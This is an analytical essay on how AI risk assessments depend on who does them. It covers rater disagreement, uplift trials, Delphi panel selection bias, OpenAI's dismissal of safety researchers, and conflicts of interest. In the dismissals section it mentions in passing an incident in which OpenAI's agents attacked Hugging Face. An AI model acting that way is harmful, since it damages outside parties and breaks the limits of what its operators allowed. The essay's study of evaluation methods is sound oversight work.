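Clean comparisons of two red teams are hard to find. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) summarises work by Hoda Heidari's group on six exercises in the technology industry. The testers were subject experts in some exercises, random samples of community members in others, and language models in others. But the teams' time, computing power and access to the model also varied, so nobody could attribute a difference in findings to who the testers were. The instructions were also often very broad, such as to look for risks to national security, which can encourage testers to concentrate on whatever is easy to explore.

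In *Red Teaming AI*, Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024) imagine three teams testing a healthcare chatbot: engineers from a competitor, academics, and advocates for underserved patients. They expect each team to pursue different concerns, which is plausible but rests on a thought experiment. In Anthropic's crop-disease exercise, which came closer to a real comparison, graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists'. However, those teams were using a model to plan a defence, and a search for unknown flaws may depend more on prior knowledge. A proper test would give several teams of each kind the same model, hours and instructions, and count the serious problems that only one kind found.

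### Many people grading the same answers

For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), Google researchers asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Most projects of this kind use three to five raters per conversation, so this dataset is unusually good for studying the raters themselves. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups. They later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

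The DICES raters agreed only weakly. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an agreement score of 0.24 for their ratings (as with kappa, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). It also finds that demographic traits predict the ratings poorly. Which group agreed most depends on the measure. Latino raters agreed with one another most on one of Aroyo and colleagues' measures, and white raters did on two others.

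A narrow group can share a view even when the broader group it belongs to does not. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compares how much raters of AI-made images agree with their own group and with everyone else. The ratio was 1.03 for Generation Z raters as a whole, so they agreed with one another barely more than with outsiders, but it was 1.38 for black Generation Z raters. Some apparent group differences, however, don't affect the ratings. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) derives a set of safety rules from each DICES group's ratings, and some of the rules unique to one group lead to the same answers as other groups' rules.

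The broadest estimate comes from Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They went through 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets with both demographic and geographical information about the raters. In simplified form, their model is

rating = overall average + rater's severity + item's harmfulness + remainder.

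Some raters are severe about nearly everything and others are lenient. Across the eight datasets, age, gender and ethnicity explained about 5% of the variation in severity on average. So did the raters' cultural zone, a group of countries whose residents answered a survey of values similarly. In a larger DICES set with raters from the United States and India, each explained between 7% and 8%.

To see how little 5% is, suppose raters' severity has a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale. The typical gap is then about 14.1 points (10 × √2) between two randomly chosen raters and about 13.8 between two raters from the same group. An organiser who balanced the groups perfectly would still have nearly all the original disagreement. With only three raters, the result would depend mostly on which individuals were chosen.

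*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) also found a small effect. The researchers had 100 people rate 150 prompts, most of them borderline, and recorded the raters' demographics, values, empathy and political views. These traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. These percentages are shares of all variation, including differences between prompts, so they aren't directly comparable with Saakyan and colleagues' 5%. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones.

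A small average effect can still change the verdict on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues estimated that in most of the datasets they could check, about 10% of the items would seem unsafe to raters from only one of up to four broad cultural groups. Without that group, those items would have passed as safe. In the larger DICES set, 107 of the 990 conversations were unsafe only to raters from countries with more traditional, security-minded values, and 23 only to raters from countries with more secular, self-expressive values. Some of these splits must be due to chance, because the method accepts as few as three raters from a group. A stricter cut-off reduces the overall share to about 3%.

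The raters' stake can also matter. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. This is good evidence for including such people when the harm is an insult or a stereotype. It applies poorly to weapons, because whether a laboratory plan would work is a question of fact, and a virologist's age or nationality should have little bearing on the answer.

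### When the graders are specialists

Specialists in the same profession can still disagree badly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists used a common rubric to rate 360 AI answers to mental health questions on eight factors. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 would be perfect and researchers often treat 0.40 as the minimum acceptable. Interviews showed that the disagreement was systematic because each psychiatrist consistently applied their own coherent clinical philosophy.

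This makes the split among Anthropic's three chemists look less like a freak result. It also gives a rough idea of how many specialists a company needs. If r is the agreement between single raters, then the reliability of the average of n raters is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

| Agreement between single raters | Reliability with 3 raters | Reliability with 12 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
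| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.84 |

Nobody has shown that biologists rating weapons scenarios agree as poorly as psychiatrists rating therapy advice. If they do, three raters are far too few, and a dozen are tolerable only at the upper end of the range. The formula also assumes that the raters are representative of their profession, but a dozen people from the same school of thought would agree closely and make the same mistakes.

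Anthropic did use about that many for an earlier model. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the biology tests on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that at least twelve experts took part and that their median uplift score was 2 out of 4. They saw the model as a "force multiplier" that saved meaningful time but did not consistently produce novel insights. A median alone shows little about how much the experts disagreed. It would be 2 if twelve experts all gave a 2, agreeing that the model is a useful time-saver. It would also be 2 if five gave a 0, two gave a 2 and five gave a 4, which would mean that five of them think the model can offer rare, world-class insights. That is close to what the novel-weapons threshold is about. For the chemists, Anthropic published enough to show the split, which told readers more than an average would have.

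Assessing cyberattack capabilities depends less on this kind of judgement, because attack software either works or doesn't. In June 2026 Anthropic cited tests of skills such as exploit development when it called Mythos 5 its most capable cyber model so far. Red-teamers inside and outside the company also tested the safeguards. Adding a few more security specialists might therefore change the assessment of the safeguards more than that of the model's ability.

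Biology outputs may become harder to judge. Ahmad and colleagues expect that, as models improve at advanced subjects, people will need more knowledge to tell how risky an output is. That leaves fewer people qualified to grade just when the scores matter most, and each grader's quirks then have more influence on the result.

### Novices, students and specialists

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps the particular people who take part. If the organisers recruit the wrong people, even a well-run trial can fail to answer their question.

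| Participants | What the trial can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Whether a model makes up for missing training | Whether it helps a professional do something new |
| People with some scientific training | Whether a model extends a partial skill | Whether an untrained person would succeed |
| Specialists | Whether a model saves time or supplies ideas they lack | Whether it increases the number of people who could do harm |

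One of the organisers of a trial of 153 novices explained in a METR (2026) post that when OpenAI's o3 overtook most virologists at troubleshooting, it remained unclear whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's full results. It found no significant difference between novices with and without LLM assistance in how many finished the three core tasks.

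Participants counted as novices if they had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, but about four-fifths were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. They lived around Boston and could spare 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They represent bright students with free time reasonably well, but people with no scientific education less well. In the group without AI, people who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells, so recruiting different participants could have changed the success rate even without AI.

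The verdict also depends on whether the analysis includes people who did not complete the trial. AI seemed to help most with growing cells. Among everyone who began the trial, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet-only group succeeded at this task, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 who remained after 25 people dropped out or missed too many sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. Counting everyone is safer, because the people who stayed in the AI group may differ from those who stayed in the internet-only group. But a determined attacker would presumably not drop out, so the results for those who stayed matter too.

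The main result also does not show that the models were useless, because so few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

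Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a very different result from a trial of computer-based biology in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They recruited ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 with a scientific or technical background who could program. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores for comparison. However, the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

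Some of these biology novices had experience testing language models or writing prompts. Even so, the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. People who were better at using the models might have shown a larger uplift. But the gap between the two trials can't be attributed entirely to their participants, because answering questions on a screen is very different from keeping cells alive.

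*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. Specialists would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. If that is right, a company that tests only novices and world experts could miss the group its model helps most. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic was the only company running expert uplift trials in July 2026, and outsiders could not replicate them.

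In some trials, the comparison group also uses an AI model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which one group of novices planned a biological task with the company's Beam model and the other used an existing model, Kimi K3. Two outside influenza specialists and a contractor's own experts wrote the marking criteria. The Beam group scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial tested only whether Beam would add to what people could already get, which is a sensible test for a company deciding on a release.

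### Which humans set the bar?

Automated tests often compare a model with "human experts", and the organisers choose those humans too. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks that involve programming, the experts needed a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning, and at least two years of Python. They had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each one they finished, and could not use AI. Biologists who had never programmed would presumably have scored lower, so the same model would have beaten the "experts" by more.

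*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that the best models scored around 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test and the experts about 22%. If the organisers had chosen virologists who averaged 40%, the models' lead would have fallen from 30 points to 12 with no change in the models. That would alter a verdict based on whether a model "exceeds experts", though it might not alter one based on what the model can do.

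Readers often can't check who the human participants were or how they worked. *HumanVQA* (2026) examines reports on 101 tests of models that interpret images, an area with far less need for secrecy than biology. Only 49 compare the models with people, and only one of those states a time limit for them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls for developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited.

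### Would automation make the team irrelevant?

If a computer sets the same tasks and marks them by the same rules each time, two operators should get nearly the same score whatever their backgrounds. Automation removes some of the disagreement between graders and lets a company repeat a test on every new version of a model, which few experts would have the patience to do.

But people still decide what the computer tests. OpenAI built some of its automated tests for DALL-E 3 from prompts its red-teamers had written, then used GPT-4 to generate more like them. A subject the red-teamers hadn't thought of was unlikely to enter the tests this way, however many prompts GPT-4 produced. Another GPT-4 system checked the results against the behaviour OpenAI wanted, so the company's staff also decided what counted as a failure.

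The software can affect who can take part. CSET found that ready-made tools are built around a fixed view of the threat, while flexible ones require testers to write code. A virologist who doesn't program may therefore be limited to testing for the dangers the tool's developers had in mind. CSET also found that the documentation for the tools it surveyed didn't discuss how reliable the AI scorers were.

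AI graders don't reliably reproduce the judgements of people missing from a red team. Saakyan and colleagues asked four small models to predict which items raters from different cultures would consider unsafe. On two datasets, the models did better than answering "unsafe" every time, but on the third they didn't do so consistently. Larger models may do better. It was more promising to have a model pick out the items on which cultures were likely to disagree, so that organisers could send those to a more varied group.

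Automated tests have not yet replaced experts in assessing the risk of novel biological weapons. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview lists five kinds of biological test, three of which relied on human participants. When MCNAIR reviewed the verdict on Mythos 5.1, the newest automated test it knew of for the novel-weapons threshold was from May 2026.

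## What happens when invited experts decline and dissenters leave?

Experts who decline an invitation, or leave a panel partway through, change its average verdict only if their opinions differ from those of the people who stay. The change can be large even if the organisers are fair. In a June 2026 study of AI risk led by researchers at MIT, about four-fifths of the invitees whom the organisers could track never took part, and nobody knows what they would have answered. Exits from AI companies get more publicity, because several safety researchers have left or lost their jobs in open disputes. The larger effect of those exits may be that colleagues who keep their jobs say less.

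### How refusals shift an average

Let Y be an expert's opinion, such as the probability they give to a disaster, and let R be the chance that the expert takes part if invited. Over many panels, someone with an R of 0.3 counts as three-tenths of a member. The average opinion on the panel is therefore E(RY)/E(R), where E means the average over all qualified people. Subtracting everyone's average opinion, E(Y), gives the selection error:

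participants' mean − everyone's mean = Cov(R, Y) / E(R).

The covariance, Cov(R, Y), is the average product of each person's difference from the average R and their difference from the average Y. It is positive if worried people are keener to take part, negative if they are less keen, and zero if opinion and willingness are unrelated.

Suppose a field has 100 experts. Half put the risk of some disaster at 20% and half at 2%, so the average is 11%. An organiser invites them all, and 30% of the worried half accept but only 10% of the unworried half do. The panel then has 15 worried members and 5 unworried ones, and its mean is 15.5%, which is 4.5 points above the field's average. The formula gives the same error. The average acceptance rate, R, is 0.2. For each worried expert, R is 0.1 above average and the risk estimate is 9 points above average. For each unworried expert, both are below average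 by the same amounts. Multiplying the two differences gives 0.9 for every expert, so the covariance is 0.9 and the error is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 points.

One worried member and three unworried ones then drop out, perhaps because people who see little risk find the discussion a waste of time. The remaining 14 worried and 2 unworried members average 17.75%. If the unworried experts had been more willing than the worried ones to join and stay, the average would have shifted down instead of up.

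| | Worried experts keener | Unworried experts keener |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 experts | 11% | 11% |
| The 20 who accept | 15.5% | 6.5% |
| The 16 who stay | 17.75% | 4.25% |

Both panels come from the same profession, with the same 20% acceptance rate and the same number of dropouts, but one ends up about four times as worried as the other. A response rate therefore can't show whether a panel leans, or which way. Inviting more people doesn't fix this. If 1,000 such experts were invited instead of 100, the panel would have 200 members and its mean would still be wrong, at 15.5%, but with a narrower margin of error. The median would be even further off in this case, at 20%, because 15 of the 20 members give that answer.

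Refusals could make a group of AI assessors either more or less worried than experts in general. Someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated may see no reason to spend time estimating them. A worried expert may refuse to help a company whose work they want to stop, or may refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement that would prevent them from warning people. A public survey of AI risk could therefore easily include too many worried experts, and a company's red team too few.

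In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the organisers could observe part of the difference in R. The panel's figures imply that people with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely to respond as other invitees, but correcting for this hardly changed the forecasts. Unequal willingness to respond doesn't bias an average if the more and less willing groups give similar answers.

### The 272-expert Delphi study

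A Delphi study collects experts' judgements in several anonymous rounds. After each round, members see the group's answers and may revise their own. Noetel describes the MIT-led study, which had 272 members and ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

The organisers recruited members in four ways. They e-mailed people in a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asked members to nominate colleagues, put up a public self-nomination form, and approached people through professional networks. They could track responses only to the e-mails and nominations. They invited 826 people in those two ways, and 163 (20%) joined. The other 109 members came through the form or the networks, and their response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it.

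For each risk, members divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy. Members with expertise in dangerous capabilities gave an average of 21.5% to catastrophic harm from those capabilities if companies and governments carried on as they were, and 12% if companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The study's category includes deception, persuasion and political strategy as well as weapons and hacking.

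The 95% confidence interval around the 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It allows for chance differences among people like those who took part, but not for any difference between them and the people who declined. If a fifth of invitees take part, then

all invitees' mean = 0.2 × participants' mean + 0.8 × non-participants' mean.

The figure for all invitees would be 8.3% if the non-participants would have averaged 5%, and 28.3% if they would have averaged 30%. Both results are outside the published interval. The calculation is only illustrative, because the 20% response rate covers every field, and only the 120 members who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities were eligible to rate them.

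The organisers' caveats suggest that the true figure for the profession is lower. They note that people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more concerned than other experts. Members also rated only risks in their own areas, which may especially concern them. The organisers add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

The entry rules probably had a similar effect before anyone accepted or declined. The organisers defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge or experience of AI's harms. Members needed two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. A machine-learning engineer who had never worked on risk, perhaps because the risks seemed far-fetched, would generally not have qualified. Only nine members said they worked for a frontier AI company, compared with 102 at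 universities.

One question provides a weak check on whether specialists rate their own field as more dangerous. When members of every field chose the three risks that worried them most, 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities, which tied for fourth. When only people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities rated the severity of that risk, it tied for first. But these are different tasks, and weapons and cyberattacks ranked at or near the top in both.

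Comparing the result with other forecasts doesn't show how large the lean is either. Noetel cites tournament forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, the highest of which is about a sixtieth of the Delphi figure. But those forecasters were estimating the chance of an event that killed hundreds of millions of people, and a $100 billion loss is a much lower threshold.

The wording of the results also matters when the panel consists of volunteers. The top takeaway on the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The sentence below it more accurately attributes the figure to the experts' judgement. The paper describes the numbers more carefully still, as a summary of the members' beliefs rather than calibrated real-world frequencies.

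### Who leaves between rounds?

Of the 272 members, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds and 58 did not. For any given gap in opinion, losing these members would matter much less than losing the people who never joined, because

error = share missing × (mean of those present − mean of those missing).

If the missing experts' estimates differed from the participants' by 10 points on average, losing 21% of a panel would shift its average by about 2 points, while missing 80% of the invitees would shift it by 8. The 2-point shift would occur only if the organisers discarded the leavers' answers. If they kept the leavers' first estimates in the final average, the study would lose only the revisions those people might have made.

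The organisers have published the study's data. If the files link each member's answers across rounds, anyone can compare the September estimates of members who left with those of members who stayed. Noetel doesn't report this comparison, and for a single risk it would reliably detect only large differences. Suppose a fifth of the 120 dangerous-capabilities experts left, or about 25 people. The published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 26 points between individual estimates, so the difference between the 25 leavers and 95 stayers would have a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, and a gap of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Pooling all 24 risks would make the test more sensitive, but the gain would be limited because the same people rated several risks. If the files also record how each member joined, comparing self-nominated and invited members would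 test the organisers' suspicion about volunteers.

There is little direct evidence on whether people with minority views leave Delphi studies more often than others. It is plausible, since someone who keeps seeing that the group disagrees with them may tire of explaining why. *Improving design choices in Delphi studies in medicine* (Veugelers, Gaakeer and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work suggesting that, as rounds multiply, even holdouts may tire and move towards the average, or drop out. The paper's own study can't test this because nobody dropped out. It asked 20 Dutch emergency physicians to agree on minimum standards for emergency departments, and all 20 answered in all eight rounds and a final confirmation.

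The physicians reached consensus on 96% of the items in the main part of the study. Nobody left, so departures can't explain that figure, but persuasion or fatigue could. The group returned to an agreed item only if at least two members made a similar case for doing so, which meant a lone dissenter could not reopen it.

A computer simulation shows how much apparent agreement can come from conformity alone. In *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, Birko, Dove and Özdemir gave simulated experts random opinions in the first round, so that any initial agreement was accidental. In later rounds, each expert moved towards the average of a nearby cluster of opinion:

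new rating = c × cluster average + (1 − c) × old rating.

Here c measures conformity, or how far an expert moves toward the average rating in their cluster. At a c of 0 the expert doesn't move, and at 0.5 an expert who gave a 4 in a cluster averaging 6 moves to 5. With 20 experts and 12 questions, varying c from 0 to 1 changed the share of pairs in agreement by up to 0.48, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Another common measure, the spread of the middle half of the ratings, changed by only 0.08. Whether conformity looks like consensus can therefore depend on which measure the organiser chooses.

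Birko and colleagues did not vary dropout, so their simulation can't compare the effects of experts leaving and experts conforming. Real experts also conform for good reasons, such as hearing a better argument. In the MIT-led study, members saw charts of the group's ratings, other members' comments, and summaries (at least some of them AI-generated) of those comments. Any of these could have informed members or just encouraged them to move towards the group.

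Longer exercises give people more chances to leave. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lasted four months, and its finding that superforecasters and experts hardly changed one another's views depends on the people who were willing to keep arguing. That finding would understate how far argument can move people if open-minded participants left first, and overstate it if the most stubborn gave up in frustration. The dropout rate alone couldn't show which happened. That would require the leavers' last forecasts and evidence of whether they had begun to change their minds.

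### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Company staff assess a model before outsiders do. When one of them leaves, nobody publishes that person's last estimate of the danger. Outsiders mostly learn about these departures when there is a dispute.

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. Wang had co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

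OpenAI says the three broke its rules on handling information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company said it acted after a thorough investigation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not publicly specify them. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

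Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. Their individual accounts differ. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak said the company told him orally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which he described as his job. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it but it had not. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

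On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In it, they deny being the source of a leak to a news site about OpenAI's ability to monitor its advanced model line, Astra. They say communications about their dismissal have made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that were normal a month earlier. They also fear that OpenAI will use the case to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors.

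OpenAI continued that work, and in November it named METR as one of its four embedded assessors. It gave those assessors much narrower access than an employee has, as the researchers had feared, but nothing published shows that the dismissals were the reason.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute on the evidence so far. OpenAI has presumably seen logs and messages that the public has not, while the researchers have an incentive to present their conduct favourably. Both accounts could be partly right, since someone can break a rule on handling information while doing safety work that managers find inconvenient.

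The effect on OpenAI's internal assessments depends less on the motive for the dismissals than the public argument suggests. For staff who assess models, R is the chance that they still work there when the company reaches its verdict. Suppose a company enforces its information rules fairly, but its most worried staff work most closely with outside evaluators and so handle far more sensitive exchanges. They would break the rules more often, even if they were as careful as everyone else in each exchange. Fair enforcement would then remove them at a higher rate, and the remaining staff would be less worried on average. Three dismissals are far too few to show whether this is happening at OpenAI.

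METR also lost the person at OpenAI who knew its investigation best. A replacement may be equally helpful, but will know that OpenAI dismissed the previous contact and that he attributes his dismissal to how he talked to METR.

### Earlier exits

OpenAI had made a similar accusation in 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported that it had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team, for allegedly leaking information. They wrote that it was unclear what the two men had leaked. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz relays Aschenbrenner's account that he had written a memo about protecting the company's secrets from espionage, shared it with the board after a major security incident, and received an official warning for doing so.

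Others left by choice. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, left in May 2024. In August, Fortune (2024) reported on a wave of resignations by safety researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left, suspected that many of them agreed with him that OpenAI was close to building human-level AI and not ready for what that would involve. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

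Resigning can help a dissenter be heard. Fortune (2024) reported that the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, objected to the company's increasing limits on what he could say in published research. He hoped to be more effective at a nonprofit, partly because people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype. If worried employees regularly leave for outside groups, company staff will become less worried on average and the outside groups more worried, even though nobody has changed their mind. An observer comparing the two might then wrongly conclude that working at a company makes people complacent.

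Exit agreements can stop people who leave an AI company from criticising it publicly. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The company dropped the terms after press reports about them. In June 2024, current and former employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. It asked companies not to enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee. A hotline can be used to warn management, but it doesn't allow a former employee to make the warning public.

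In 2026, the American radio station KFGO summarised reports that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". As in October, each side gave a reason for the dismissal, and the public had no way to check either.

A company can also change who assesses its models without losing anyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company moved its work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. According to the article, the case for the move is that warnings can pile up unread in a central risk team, while assessors who sit with the engineers may catch problems sooner. But a lone assessor on a product team has fewer colleagues to back an unwelcome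 finding. Neither argument comes with evidence about which arrangement produces better verdicts.

### Lost votes and silence

When a dissenter leaves, the group loses one opinion, and the people who stay may also become less willing to state theirs. Only the first loss appears in a headcount. Call the difference between what members say and what they think shading. Then

stated mean − everyone's mean = Cov(R, Y) / E(R) + members' average shading.

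In a hypothetical safety team of 40 people, half put a risk at 20% and half at 2%, so the average is 11%. If three of the worried people leave, the average falls to 10.3%. If the 17 who remain worried then say 10% in meetings while still believing 20%, the team's stated average falls to 5.7%. The understatement lowers the average by 4.6 percentage points, more than six times the 0.7-point drop from the departures.

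Silence does further damage when people are looking for problems. If one engineer notices that a monitoring system failed and decides not to mention it, no averaging method can recover the observation. Silence can also hide reassuring opinions, because someone who thinks the danger is small may find it easier to keep quiet when their organisation's founders and their own colleagues take catastrophe for granted.

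The evidence that AI company staff are keeping quiet is suggestive but comes mostly from people who have left. Korbak et al. report fear among former colleagues but give no numbers. Kokotajlo and Brundage complained mainly about restrictions on publishing, which affect what the public learns but not necessarily what staff say in internal meetings. People who leave and then speak to reporters are also probably unhappier than those who leave quietly or stay. But according to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing the development of frontier AI, which suggests that a good number of staff did not think it too risky at the time to take a public position on safety. We don't know whether they would sign the same petition after the dismissals.

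Someone could measure shading by asking the same employees for the same estimate twice, once in a signed internal assessment and once anonymously through an outside body. The average difference would show how much people hold back, and repeating the survey after a contested dismissal would show whether they now hold back more. If Apollo's team embedded at OpenAI ran the survey, it could miss the people most likely to stay silent, because the team may speak freely only to employees whom the company has approved in advance.

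## Do ties to companies, funders or movements change what assessors find?

Ties to companies change verdicts in medicine. Studies sponsored by drug and device makers reach favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies do. No comparable figure exists for AI, where the argument so far is about funding, employment and marriage ties. Some critics of METR, the evaluator that both Anthropic and OpenAI chose, say its staff are too close to AI companies to judge them harshly. Others object to its links with the effective altruism movement.

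### Which way a tie pushes

A conflict of interest is a tie that could sway an assessor's judgement, or that a reasonable outsider would think could. The definition includes the outsider's view because nobody can observe what swayed a judgement, and even the person who made it may not know. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a similar test that METR applies to its own staff. Under it, staff should write down a possible conflict in full and ask whether an outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less.

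Most ties could push a verdict in either direction.

| Tie | Why the verdict might be more reassuring | Why it might be more alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The assessor wants another contract | The client wants to show that it hired someone strict |
| Shares | A shareholder loses money if a bad verdict delays the release | A shareholder in a rival may gain from the delay |
| A past job | Loyalty, old friends, or shares the person kept | A grievance, or knowledge of where the problems are |
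| A hoped-for job | The candidate doesn't want to annoy a future employer | The candidate wants to impress by finding something |
| Future access | The company may not invite a harsh assessor back | An assessor known for leniency loses the public's trust |
| Shared donors | The donor's fortune depends on the company | The donor gives money because AI frightens them |
| Family and friends | A bad verdict hurts someone close | The assessor overcorrects to avoid looking partial |
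| Shared convictions | The assessor trusts people with the same outlook | Someone who expects catastrophe reads ambiguous evidence as a warning |

Payment and shares in the company usually push assessors towards reassuring verdicts, since a developer rarely profits from a bad verdict on its own model. The effect of future access is harder to predict. Suppose an evaluator gets half its work from one company's invitations, and a harsh verdict lowers the chance of another invitation by 20 percentage points. By being harsh, the evaluator then loses a tenth of its work on average. If a lenient verdict has a 5% chance of causing a scandal that ruins the evaluator, the average loss from leniency is only a twentieth, so the evaluator does better by being lenient. If the chance of a scandal is 20%, it does better by being harsh. Leniency is therefore most tempting when outsiders are unlikely to discover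 it, and they are less likely to discover it when the company can remove evidence from the published report.

### Drug trials and drug committees

The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other backers. The sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often and drew favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of the other studies drew favourable conclusions, about 67% of the sponsored ones would.

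Standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap. A sponsor can run a trial well and still get a favorable result by comparing its drug with a weak rival, and it can leave disappointing trials unpublished. Some of the gap may not reflect bias, if companies are good at picking which products to test. Similarly, an honest AI evaluator may reach the result a developer hoped for if the developer chose the model version, tasks and comparison group.

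Evidence on individual assessors comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined votes between 1997 and 2011. Members with no financial ties voted in the manufacturer's favour about 52% of the time, and members with a financial interest in that manufacturer alone did so about 63% of the time. Members who sat on the manufacturer's advisory board and no competitor's voted in its favour about 84% of the time. Members with ties to both the manufacturer and its competitors showed no such tendency.

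These ties seldom decided the outcome. In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) found that excluding members with conflicts would have made the tally less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but would not have reversed any majority. Arithmetic shows how both findings can be true. If each of 12 members has a 52% chance of voting for the drug, the drug gets 6.2 votes on average. If three of them have ties only to the manufacturer, it gets 6.6. If all three sit on the manufacturer's advisory board, it gets 7.2, so their ties can change the outcome only when the vote is close.

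AI evaluators usually work without such a committee. If a handful of people write the only outside assessment of a company, nobody can outvote them, so a lean of the size Pham-Kanter measured would affect the verdict undiluted.

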